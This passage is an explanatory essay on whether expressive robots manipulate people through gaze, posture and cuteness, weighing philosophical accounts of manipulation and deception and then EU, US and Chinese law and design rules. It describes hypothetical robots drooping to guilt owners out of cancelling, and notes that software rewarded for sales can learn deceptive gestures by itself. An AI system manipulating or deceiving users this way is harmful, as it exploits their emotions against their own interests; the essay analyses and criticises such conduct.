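The first proposal defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason. Taken strictly, this means producing behaviour in which deliberation plays no part, as people imagine hypnosis and subliminal advertising do. None of the three robots does this. The commuter still decides whether to reach for his wallet, and the home robot's owner can think about her bank balance while the robot droops. But guilt trips and nagging don't prevent deliberation either, so the strict definition excludes most of what people ordinarily call manipulation.

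Loosely defined, manipulation is any influence that works by something other than reasons. All three robots manipulate people under this definition, because a posture is not an argument for giving, exercising or buying. So does a job applicant who wears a good suit, since one suit is poor evidence of how she will work. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives a similar example, along with graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which few people would call manipulative even if they contain no new information. Fear of lung cancer is a rational response to smoking, but that doesn't settle which emotional appeals are legitimate, which the definition was supposed to explain.

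### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

In 1996, the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that influence becomes manipulation when someone tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. The ideals that count are those of the person exerting the influence, so someone who sincerely thinks his neighbour ought to feel guilty isn't manipulating her by saying so.

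The home robot is the clearest case of manipulation. If its owner feels guilty about hurting it, and the company knows that she hasn't hurt anyone, the company has tried to produce an emotion it considers unwarranted. The care robot is probably not manipulative, since cheerfulness is a reasonable attitude toward exercise that works. The donation robot's eye contact is manipulative if it makes the commuter ashamed to disappoint a machine, which is a faulty state of mind, but not if it only makes him listen to facts about the hospital.

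Some manipulation doesn't seem to involve any faulty state of mind. If the owner feels no pity but pays £8 to stop the drooping because it annoys her, she believes nothing false and her irritation is appropriate. A teenager who nags for a phone uses the same method. Noggle's newer "Mistake Account" (2025) covers such pressure by also counting it as a mistake to act against one's own better judgement. The owner would then be manipulated if she thought the upgrade a waste of money but bought it anyway. But if £8 is a sensible price for peace, she has made no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as unsettled whether pressure always works as Noggle's newer account requires.

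### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they make them. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by trying to understand what was affecting the decision. Lying is one way to manipulate someone, but a manipulator can also exploit desires, emotions or mental shortcuts without causing a false belief.

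A robot's gesture works only if people see it, so the gesture is rarely hidden, but the strategy behind it may be. The commuter sees the robot look at him, but he may not know that the charity timed the look to increase donations. Susser and colleagues consider it plausibly manipulative for a cafeteria to put healthy food at eye level, because the arrangement works outside people's awareness and exploits a bias. The care robot's posture is a close parallel. Susser and colleagues add that manipulation always does some harm but that its benefits can justify it, so they wouldn't necessarily condemn the care robot. The robot is no longer manipulating the resident if a nurse explains to her what the posture is for.

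The home robot is the hardest to call manipulative under this definition, because its strategy is obvious. An owner who says "oh, here we go" as the robot's head sinks has understood the strategy. If she then gives in, the company has influenced her but, strictly speaking, hasn't manipulated her.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk considers this the account's main fault. One of his examples, from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, is a father who doesn't want his daughter Janice to visit New York. He tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Janice may know what he is doing. Susser and colleagues would reply that overt guilt trips are usually failed attempts at covert ones. But Janice's father may not have tried to hide anything, and he still got what he wanted.

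Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. Under that definition, a company could program two owners' robots to droop in the same way and manipulate only the less observant owner. Policymakers might then conclude that the remedy is to educate owners, when the company is at fault.

### Indifference to reasons

By Klenk's own criterion, a person acts manipulatively if they aim to make someone do, think or feel something and disregard whether their method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing it. Even when there are excellent reasons, the influence is manipulative if the influencer didn't choose the method in order to show them. Klenk first called this careless influence. He explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that he now calls it indifference because "carelessness" made people think of someone lazy, when many manipulators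 plan with great care.

To apply the criterion, one can ask whether the designers would have chosen the gesture even if it revealed no reasons. For the home robot they surely would, since a drooping head shows nothing about what the upgrade does. The droop is therefore manipulative even if the owner sees through it. For the other two robots, the answer depends on why the designers chose the gesture. A physiotherapist might have chosen high, brisk arm movements to show the resident how the exercise goes and that it can be fun. A programmer might have chosen the same movements because residents did more repetitions, without caring why. Only the programmer acted manipulatively, though the resident sees the same robot in both cases.

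The strongest objection to Klenk's account is that it makes manipulation extremely common. Most shops choose their music and lighting without asking whether these reveal reasons to buy, and parents often use whatever method works to get small children into their coats. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. If so, showing that a robot is manipulative isn't enough to show that anyone should object to it. Critics would also need to explain when indifference is harmful or disrespectful.

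### Where the verdicts differ

| Account | Donation robot | Care robot | Home robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason (strict) | No | No | No |
| Bypassing reason (loose) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Faulty states of mind | Only if it causes misplaced guilt or a false belief | Probably not | Yes, if the owner feels guilt or pity |
| Hidden influence | Yes, if the commuter doesn't know the strategy | Yes, unless someone explains it | No, if the owner sees through it |
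| Indifference to reasons | Depends why the charity chose eye contact | Depends why the designers chose the posture | Yes |

The accounts differ partly in the evidence they require. To find out whether the home robot creates misplaced guilt, an investigator would study its owners' emotions. To check for hidden influence, she would ask the owners what they noticed, and to check for indifference, she would need the company's design documents. She could not identify any of the three from the gesture alone, so a list of forbidden postures would be a poor way to prevent manipulation.

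The indifference account fits the three cases best if one also asks who gains and who loses. The resident gains from the care robot's posture even if its programmer never thought about her reasons. The home robot's owner, however, spends money because of a display that gives her no information about what she is buying.

### Whether the body language is a lie

A common complaint about expressive robots is that their body language deceives their owners. A robot that droops its head, for example, expresses disappointment it doesn't feel. The sociologist Sherry Turkle makes a similar argument about robots that seem to care for people, writing that "simulated feeling is never feeling".

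Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, thinks that this complaint runs different things together. On his definition, a robot deceives someone when it uses a signal in a way that violates the normal expectations about such signals, and this serves some ulterior end, either the robot's own or somebody else's. He distinguishes three kinds of deception by what the signal is about:

- *External state deception* concerns the outside world. A care robot might tell a resident that her daughter had phoned to ask about her exercises when she hadn't.
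- *Superficial state deception* suggests that the robot has a capacity or inner state that it lacks, such as disappointment.
- *Hidden state deception* conceals something the robot does have. For example, a robot might turn its eyes away from someone who is undressing while a camera elsewhere on its body goes on recording.

Danaher argues that the superficial kind usually isn't deception, based on a view he calls *ethical behaviourism*. Nobody can observe another person's feelings directly, so a woman judges whether her partner loves her by how he behaves. If a robot consistently behaves the same way across the whole range of situations, she has as much reason to treat its affection as genuine. This is a claim about evidence, and Danaher leaves open what feelings are.

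The home robot does badly even by this generous standard. If it droops when its owner refuses an upgrade but not when she loses her job, its behaviour is too inconsistent to be evidence of disappointment or affection. Danaher argues that facts about biology or brains shouldn't outweigh behaviour, but this argument is weaker for robots than for partners because a robot's program can reveal much more than biology or brains can. If the code lowers the robot's head whenever a sale fails, that explains the droop better than a feeling does.

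Danaher objects much more strongly to hidden state deception. He recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals serve, which he calls the Cyrano de Bergerac question. In Edmond Rostand's play, Roxane falls in love with the man who writes her letters, but they reach her in another man's name. The home robot's owner may likewise think she is responding to her companion's mood when its signals serve a sales department. Danaher calls such concealment betrayal when the robot has become something like a friend, because friends owe one another loyalty. Someone who doubts that a robot can be a friend can still accept much of this conclusion, since a company that sells a robot as a companion has invited the owner's trust.

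Even a sincere display can be manipulative. A man who is truly hurt whenever his sister won't lend him money may still make sure she sees it. If engineers somehow made the home robot able to feel real disappointment, its owner would have more reason to care about the droop, but the company would still be using the droop to sell her something.

### "They know it's a machine"

Designers can reply that nobody is fooled, because owners know they have bought a machine. This is a good answer to the charge that the droop gives owners a false belief. The philosophers Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, whom Danaher discusses, go further and argue that humanlike cues trigger emotional reactions immediately, without any belief about the robot's mind. The facial reactions to NAO's gaze give this argument some support.

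But if the reaction doesn't depend on what people believe, as this defence assumes, then telling them the truth won't remove it. The influence then looks less like deception and more like a way to bypass their judgement. People can also know that a robot is a machine without knowing that its maker tested the droop on other customers.

Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, classify robots by what they claim about themselves. A robot at Level 0 claims nothing human. At Level 1 it has humanlike features but reminds people that it is a machine. At Level 2 it implies that it has goals of its own, and at Level 3 it claims feelings or a lasting self. They think Level 1 should be the norm, Level 2 needs a strong justification such as better health, and Level 3 is acceptable only in rare cases such as preventing a suicide.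 They describe an experiment with a robot approaching Level 3, a NAO that tried to influence people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. The robot had more influence when it said it would be happy if people used its guess than when it referred to its computer vision.

The framework is harder to apply to a robot that doesn't speak. The home robot never says it is sad, which suggests Level 2, but its drooping shoulders can hardly mean anything else, which suggests Level 3. A company could exploit this ambiguity by having its robot use posture to convey a message that it would not be allowed to put into words.

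Another reply is that a robot's display is like acting. In *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, Coeckelbergh (2017) compares the illusions that machines create to stage magic and performance. The comparison works well for a robot that plays the villain in a game with children. People at a magic show want to be fooled, and they know when the show is over. The home robot's owner never asked for a performance about her subscription, and it has no obvious end. Calling the display acting doesn't excuse using it to sell her something.

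### Cuteness and other dark patterns

Designers call a feature a *dark pattern* if it exploits people's psychology to push them towards something they don't want. A hidden cancel button on a website is one example. *Identifying Dark Patterns in Social Robot Behavior* (Dula, Rosero and Phillips, 2025) suggests ways robots could do this through the emotional bonds people form with them, particularly in elder care and children's education.

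Cherie Lacey and Catherine Caudwell argue that cuteness can be a dark pattern. Their article in The Conversation, *Super cute home robots are coming*, describes companion robots that are meant to be extremely appealing, but that also connect to the internet, use cameras, and recognise the faces and voices of family and friends. They are concerned about how this appeal affects people's view of the risks to their personal information. For example, an owner who would never put a networked camera in her bedroom might let a cute robot with a camera follow her there.

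Unlike the droop, a robot's cuteness is always present and isn't tied to a particular request. Owners can plainly see it, so on the hidden-influence account, whether it manipulates them depends on whether they realise that it makes them less careful. Many people buy a cute robot because they enjoy cute things, and giving them what they want isn't a trick. Cuteness is most plausibly a dark pattern when it makes people overlook something they would otherwise refuse. In an article quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *Human vulnerability to 'cuteness' could open door for robots, Co-Director opines* (2026), the legal scholar Ryan Calo says the problem with any technology in the home is that "someone else designed and controls it".

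### The argument from involuntariness

People's bodily reactions to robots can be used to argue that designers who use a robot's gaze or posture as signals are manipulating people. The argument is that people can't help responding to these signals, and that anyone who causes a response people can't help is manipulating them.

Even if some reactions to a robot's gestures and gaze are involuntary, that doesn't make the influence manipulative. A smoke alarm makes people jump without manipulating them. Beliefs can be involuntary too. Someone who looks out of the window and sees rain can't choose to believe that it is dry, but a friend who tells her to look is only giving her evidence. Manipulation also doesn't require an involuntary response. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago leads Othello to murder by giving him false evidence, which Othello thinks about at length.

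The argument is also missing a step from reaction to choice, since a commuter may smile at the donation robot and walk on. It could be repaired by adding that using an involuntary response to change someone's choice is manipulative when the response has no bearing on whether the choice is a good one. This is more plausible, but it is close to the loose version of bypassing reason and has the same problem. Most people wouldn't call a shop assistant manipulative because her friendly smile makes a customer smile back before he has thought about it, and perhaps stay a little longer.

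It still matters whether people can help reacting to the robot's droop. If they can't, a company can't fairly defend the gesture by telling them to ignore it, especially if they depend on the robot.

### What a company adds to a smile

A shop assistant may also smile for money, and her employer may have trained her to do it. Profit and design therefore aren't enough to distinguish the home robot from ordinary commerce. The difference lies more in how a company can select the robot's signals and how little else constrains them.

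Suppose a company tests three ways for a robot to react when its owner refuses an upgrade, each on 10,000 robots. Within a week, 200 owners change their minds and buy if the robot nods politely, 210 if it keeps still and 320 if it droops. The company then installs the droop on every robot. It could do this without anyone there thinking about guilt. The droop would have had the best result whether the extra buyers had reconsidered the upgrade's merits, pitied the robot or just wanted it to stop. This is the indifference Klenk describes, and an outsider could check for it by looking at what the company measured.

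If software runs the test and picks the winner by itself, there may be no one who intended to manipulate anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to treat such cases, including denying that they are manipulation, calling them manipulation in a looser sense, or holding the designers responsible for not taking enough care. Holding the designers responsible seems best for the home robot, because the company chose to reward sales and could easily have predicted that sulking might increase them.

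A person's smile also has limits that a robot's lacks. The shop assistant gets tired, dislikes some customers and would be embarrassed if one of them accused her of faking it. Borenstein and Arkin point out in *Robotic Nudges* that a designer can control a robot's behaviour more precisely than one person can control another's. The robot can droop in exactly the same way at the hundredth refusal as at the first, in every home that has one.

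A robot's influence can differ from home to home. Susser and colleagues argue that digital technology is well suited to manipulation because it reveals each person's weaknesses and adapts to them. They cite a 2017 newspaper report that Facebook claimed it could tell when teenagers felt stressed or worthless, though the company said it had never used this to target advertising. A shop assistant may notice that a customer looks lonely, but a robot in the kitchen could have two years of recordings to learn from. It could learn, for example, that its owner gives in most easily on Sunday evenings after her children have left.

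A robot has to hold some posture when its owner declines a purchase, but that doesn't entitle a company to choose the posture that sells most. Companies sometimes argue that any posture will influence people. Defenders of nudges make the same argument, since a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a crowded underground train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but a man still isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door on purpose.

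### Persuasion for someone's own good

Measuring a gesture's effect and tuning it can also be kind. If a care robot's brisk movements help a resident walk to the dining room again, its designers should want to know which movements help most. A rule against any emotional influence would leave the resident with an inexpressive robot, and she might do fewer exercises.

Borenstein and Arkin discuss robots that *nudge* people, meaning that they influence choices without forbidding or forcing them. A robot could smile when children share their toys and look disappointed when they don't, or tap a parent on the shoulder when a child has been alone in front of the television for hours. In favour of nudging, they note that people are forgetful and distracted, and sometimes put themselves at great risk. They distinguish positive nudges, such as encouragement, from negative ones, such as signs of disappointment,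 and warn that the negative ones may anger people and make them avoid the robot. The care robot's cheerfulness is therefore safer than a droop when the resident skips a session, though both might serve her health.

How much control the person has also matters. Borenstein and Arkin describe an "opt in" design, in which the robot nudges only people who have chosen to be nudged, an "opt out" design, in which it nudges people until they turn the nudging off, and a "no way out" design, in which people can avoid the nudging only by not using the robot. Opting in would answer many of the objections to the care robot. A resident who says "be cheerful, and don't let me off" knows the strategy and has reasons for wanting it, much as someone might ask a friend to nag him about smoking. An opt-out design protects her less, because people tend to keep default settings.

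Babel and colleagues want consent to be a conversation that covers examples of what the robot might do and who has a stake in it, rather than a line in a user agreement. They would consider letting a robot tell a chemotherapy patient that it will be very upset if he doesn't take his medicine, provided he agreed to this beforehand. It seems strange that he would need such emotional pressure. If he wants help to keep taking the tablets, the robot should first try reminding him of his own reasons for taking them.

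Some philosophers think that the word "manipulation" makes people too suspicious of such influence. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation is a common and often valuable part of human life, including romance, and Shlomo Cohen argues that it smooths over awkwardness between people. *Autonomy and online manipulation* (Klenk and Hancock, 2019) argues that manipulation doesn't by definition reduce autonomy, and that whether a technology does so has to be tested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who uses a manipulative tactic to stop a friend from going back to an abusive partner, after she has decided for herself to leave. He may be right to do it, though another way that worked would be better.

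The donation robot is harder to defend on these grounds, because the commuter isn't the one who benefits. Borenstein and Arkin (2016) call nudging people for the good of society more controversial than nudging them for their own good. The commuter also can't opt in, since the robot has to catch his eye before it can ask him anything. The charity can still make it easy for him to refuse. After the first glance, the robot could say what £5 pays for and look away while he decides.

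## Laws and design rules on manipulative robots

An owner who feels manipulated by her robot can complain to a regulator, but the regulator can act only if the company has broken a rule. Suppose a company sells the drooping home robot in the European Union with a €10 monthly subscription. When an owner says she wants to cancel, the robot lowers its head, lets its arms hang and looks at the floor. She changes her mind and pays for another year.

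The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. Article 5(1)(a) protects everyone from harmful manipulation, and Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. Both have applied since February 2025. The amendment in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, left both unchanged and added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

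The European Commission explains the bans in guidelines first published in February 2025. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

### Proving harmful manipulation

Under Article 5(1)(a), a regulator must establish every condition in the table and a plausible causal link from the technique to the decision and from the decision to the harm.

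| What the regulator must show | Evidence that would help | Difficulty with the home robot |
|---|---|---|
| The company sold, supplied or used an AI system | Technical documents | Easy |
| The system used a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Design notes and records of tests on customers | Moderate, if the company hands over its files |
| The technique aims to distort behaviour materially, or has that effect | Cancellations with and without the droop | Moderate |
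| It does so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Studies of what owners understood | Hard |
| The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Financial and medical records | Very hard |

A robot that holds a conversation is almost certainly an AI system, but a toy that plays one recorded movement whenever someone presses "cancel" might not be, because the European Commission's transparency guidelines (2026) exclude simple rule-based responses.

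The owner can see the robot droop, so the gesture isn't subliminal in the usual sense. The European Commission also counts influence as subliminal when people are unaware of how it works or how it affects them, which might cover an owner who never connects the posture with her decision. But most of the Commission's examples are images or sounds too brief or faint to notice.

The term "purposefully manipulative" fits better. The European Commission uses it for techniques designed to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. One example is a system that changes people's moods with background sounds or images. Unlike the philosophers' hidden-influence account, the ban covers influence that people notice but can't control or resist. It also covers systems that learn manipulative techniques by themselves, so a company can't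 avoid the ban by showing that its software chose the drooping gesture.

Deception requires false or misleading information, and a robot's lowered head conveys little that is specific enough to be false. The case for deception would be stronger if the robot also falsely told its owner that cancelling would erase its memories of her family.

The company could easily find out whether the droop changes decisions. If 80% of owners who ask to cancel go through with it when the robot keeps still, but only 70% do when it droops, the posture changes about one decision in ten. Regulators needn't identify the owners whose minds it changed. Under a test the European Commission borrows from consumer law, they consider whether the technique is likely to affect an average member of the group it targets. They can consider particular people instead when the manipulation is personalised. Without the company's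 figures, a regulator would have to rely on published experiments, none of which tested cancellations. In those experiments, gestures sometimes persuaded people, sometimes made no difference and sometimes backfired.

Even if the droop changed an owner's decision, it may not have impaired her ability to make an informed one. According to the European Commission, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. The owner knows what the subscription costs and how to end it, but she probably doesn't know that the company chose the posture because it reduces cancellations. A regulator could argue that this gap is enough, but the impairment has to be substantial. One way to test the argument would be to tell a random half of the owners who stayed how the company chose the posture. If many more of them then cancelled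 than in the other half, not knowing this had probably affected their decision to stay.

The case would most likely fail because the harm is too small: the owner has lost €120 on a service she meant to give up. The European Commission's factors for judging whether harm is significant include its severity, its duration, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. If 100,000 owners each lost the same amount, the company would gain €12 million. But the effects on each individual must also be material and significant, so a regulator probably couldn't prove significant harm by adding up small losses.

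Psychological harm could be enough for the ban to apply if a robot made its owner seriously dependent on it. The European Commission gives the example of a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. The ban doesn't cover a humanlike companion that makes people more engaged but is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the guidelines recommend interpreting the bans narrowly.

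### Exploiting age, disability or social situation

Under Article 5(1)(b), the regulator doesn't have to prove that the technique impaired an informed decision, which is one of the harder conditions to meet, because the people the article protects may already be less able to make one. The regulator still has to show a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, though a loss that is minor for most adults may be significant for a child or a frail older person.

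Suppose the robot's owner is 84 and has a failing memory. She has asked to cancel five times, forgetting each attempt, and has bought €3,000 of extras after the robot drooped in similar ways. Her financial harm is much easier to call significant, but to apply Article 5(1)(b) the regulator must also show that the system exploited a vulnerability due to her age. If the robot droops the same way for everyone, the European Commission would normally apply Article 5(1)(a) instead. Article 5(1)(b) fits better if the company aimed the droop at older owners, or if its software learned that they give in more often and made the robot droop more for them.

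Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b), because anyone can be lonely. A lonely man of 50 would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a), even though loneliness may be one of the main reasons people become attached to a robot.

The European Commission's examples involving children include an AI toy that rewards them for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture, and a humanlike system that fosters unhealthy attachment. A sad expression alone is much milder than either. The children in Paris who changed a bead when QTrobot looked sad came to no harm.

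The bans in Article 5 do not rule out care robots. The European Commission warns about robots that force older people into activities against their will and seriously damage their mental health, but says that assistive robots in general can be beneficial. It also accepts subliminal techniques in physical rehabilitation if they meet medical standards and the patient or a legal representative explicitly consents. Article 5 is therefore unlikely to prohibit a robot from cheerfully encouraging a resident to do her leg exercises if she has agreed to it.

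### Ordinary consumer law

The owner who lost €120 has a better chance under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which does not require significant harm. It prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, including whether to keep paying for something. It applies to products as well as websites, so it can cover a physical robot.

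To decide whether a practice is aggressive, authorities consider, among other things, whether a company makes it disproportionately hard to end a contract. A robot that droops once and then cancels immediately adds hardly any difficulty, but one that droops, asks for a reason and then follows its owner around might add enough to count.

The directive also lists practices that are always unfair, including explicitly telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in danger if they don't buy. A robot that said "they'll scrap me if you cancel" would come close to this, although a robot has no livelihood. Only hanging its head would not, because the rule requires an explicit statement. A regulator would have to challenge the posture under the more general provisions, and would again need evidence of its effect.

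The EU's Digital Services Act also bans dark patterns, but only in the interfaces of online platforms, so the ban wouldn't normally apply to a robot in someone's home.

### Telling people that they face a machine

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to design interactive AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The only grace period gave companies until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-generated content from systems already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

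The European Commission names humanoid robots and robotic pets among the systems covered. A company needn't inform people that they are dealing with AI if this is obvious, and visible mechanical parts make it more obvious. But a company can't rely on this exception if children, older people or people with disabilities may use the product and would find it less obvious that it uses AI. The maker of a household humanoid would therefore be wise to include a notice even if the robot has visible mechanical parts.

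One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. Where people may form emotional attachments, as they do with AI companions, the European Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary. The robot must also disclose what it is when someone asks. Article 50 requires a company to disclose the AI, but not a human operator, such as an employee controlling the robot through a virtual-reality headset.

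Most owners never held the false belief that an Article 50 notice is meant to correct. A notice is also unlikely to stop reactions that persist whatever people believe about the robot. For example, people's cheek muscles responded to NAO's gaze regardless of their beliefs about it. The European Commission accepts that deceptive techniques can distort behaviour despite a notice, so a company that complies with Article 50 may still break Article 5.

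A more relevant notice would explain the strategy: "This robot looks sad when you cancel because that makes people less likely to leave." The owner might still pity the robot, but she would have a reason not to act on her pity. Nobody has tested such a notice with a robot. It could also lose its effect, since people learn to ignore banners they see every day.

### Limits on reading people's emotions

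The AI Act regulates machines that recognise emotions more strictly than machines that display them. An *emotion recognition system* infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their face or voice. A robot that droops when it detects a tremor in its owner's voice contains such a system, but a robot that droops at every cancellation, or uses purchase records to decide when to droop, does not.

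Three sets of rules apply to these systems:

- **At work and in education**, the Act prohibits them except for medical or safety reasons. A shop robot may be allowed to read customers' faces, but it can't monitor the sales staff's moods.
- **Elsewhere**, they are high-risk systems, and their makers will have to meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight. The amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers explain that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.
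- **Since 2 August 2026**, organisations that use them have had to inform the people exposed to them. They don't have to explain under the Act why they are reading people's emotions, though data protection law may require it.

The duty to inform has a gap for private use. The European Commission explains that people who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have the duties of a professional user. Under the Act, someone who owns a robot that reads faces doesn't have to warn her dinner guests, although the robot's maker still has duties.

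The guidelines on prohibited practices also distinguish reading emotions to help people from reading them to exploit people. The European Commission calls it manipulation when a system secretly infers consumers' emotions to offer them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. A robot that waited until its owner felt loneliest to suggest an upgrade would fit this description, but the prohibition in Article 5 would still require significant harm.

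### The United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive commercial practices, which covers physical products and software. In *Unfair and Deceptive Robots* (2015), the legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog argues that this makes the FTC the best agency to protect people who buy robots. The agency already deals with what companies tell customers, how they organise themselves and how they design products, and Hartzog thinks all three matter for robots. He favours a light but steady approach that leaves the industry room to grow.

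The FTC considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. A company could reply that reasonable owners know a robot has no feelings. As in Europe, the case would be stronger if the robot made a false statement about what happens after cancellation, or if the company advertised the robot as autonomous and hid its human operator.

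A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Under the FTC's 1980 policy on unfairness, a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial, so the €120 losses of the 100,000 owners would count for more than under Article 5. But emotional distress doesn't ordinarily count as substantial injury under the policy, whereas the European Commission says psychological harm can count under Article 5.

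The FTC would also have to explain why the owner couldn't reasonably avoid the loss, even though she could have ignored the robot's droop and cancelled. It would need evidence that feeling sorry for the robot makes it hard for people to go through with the cancellation, not just that they can't help feeling sorry.

Another federal law requires companies that sell subscriptions online to offer a simple way to stop the charges. In 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had signed people up to Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. Those claims concerned screens and buttons, but a robot could raise the same problem if it made its owner sit through a sad performance before it accepted a cancellation. If the robot drooped without delaying the cancellation, the gesture would be harder to challenge.

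### China

In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft measures on AI products and services that imitate human personality and communication and interact emotionally with the public. Several clauses applied more directly to home robots than anything in Article 5 of the EU AI Act. The draft barred providers from using emotional traps to lead people into unreasonable decisions, and from making psychological control or dependence a design goal. It required emotional companions to offer an easy way to leave and barred them from stopping people who wanted to. Services also had to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

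The draft did not require emotional traps to cause significant harm, so a regulator could have objected to the robot's droop over €120. The regulator would still have had to decide what makes keeping a subscription unreasonable. The clause on leaving covered only ending a conversation, which an owner can do while the company keeps charging her.

The definition included text, images, sound and video but was not limited to them. The rules would probably have covered a talking humanoid because of its conversational service. It is less clear whether they would have covered a silent robot that communicated only by posture. Regulators often revise drafts after consultation, so these clauses show what the agency wanted to prevent, not necessarily what companies must now do.

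### Rules for designers

Designers can prevent some of these problems before a court decides what counts as significant harm. Some proposals for doing so have more supporting evidence than others.

**Following a standard on emulated empathy.** The engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7014 in 2024. The standard gives ethical considerations and practices for designing and using systems, including robots and software, that identify, respond to or simulate emotions and other mental states. Its support comes from expert agreement rather than trials comparing products built with and without it. Following it can lead a team to consider why a robot should look sad, but doesn't guarantee a good design decision.

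A rule could keep emotional displays out of sales and consent by requiring the robot to adopt a neutral posture as soon as its owner mentions a payment, a cancellation or permission to record, and to keep it until she has decided. The evidence for this rule is indirect. Students pitied a collapsing robot arm, and children changed their beads for a sad QTrobot, but Buracchio's emotional NAO was hardly more persuasive than the neutral one. The rule is still sensible because the owner loses so little when the robot stays neutral. She needs to know the price and the terms, and she can't learn them from a drooping head.

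A neutral posture is hard to find. A robot that usually chats and gestures may seem offended if it freezes when it hears the word "cancel". Designers could test several postures and choose the one people find least expressive. They could also let the owner cancel on her phone, away from the robot.

One proposal is for the company to test the robot with its expressive cues switched off. It would randomly assign owners to the usual robot or to one that gives the same information in the same voice but keeps its head and arms still. Researchers have used this method throughout the experiments on persuasion, so it has the best scientific basis of these proposals. The test could also be fairly small. If 70% of owners in one group and 80% in the other went through with a cancellation, a test with about 300 owners in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

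A difference in how many owners stay subscribed wouldn't prove manipulation, because a gesture might have helped people understand the offer. The company should therefore also check whether owners can state the price, and ask them a month later whether they are glad they stayed. If more people stay subscribed with the expressive robot but they are no better informed and regret staying more, the company has good reason to remove the gesture.

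The AI Act exempts research done before a product goes on sale, but the European Commission points out that this exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A company that tests a robot's sad posture on paying customers to check whether it complies with the law could therefore break it. It would be safer to start with laboratory volunteers who make small payments with real money and learn the purpose of the test afterwards.

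**Not rewarding the robot for sales.** If software adjusts a robot's gestures to maximise renewals, it may learn to lower the robot's head without anyone suggesting it. The European Commission warns that AI systems can learn deceptive techniques because those techniques improve performance. A company could instead reward the robot for completing the owner's request, including a request to cancel, and record which results it used to choose each gesture. The experiments on gaze and gestures don't test whether this makes robots less manipulative. The record would still help a regulator, who would otherwise have to guess the company's aim from the gesture itself.
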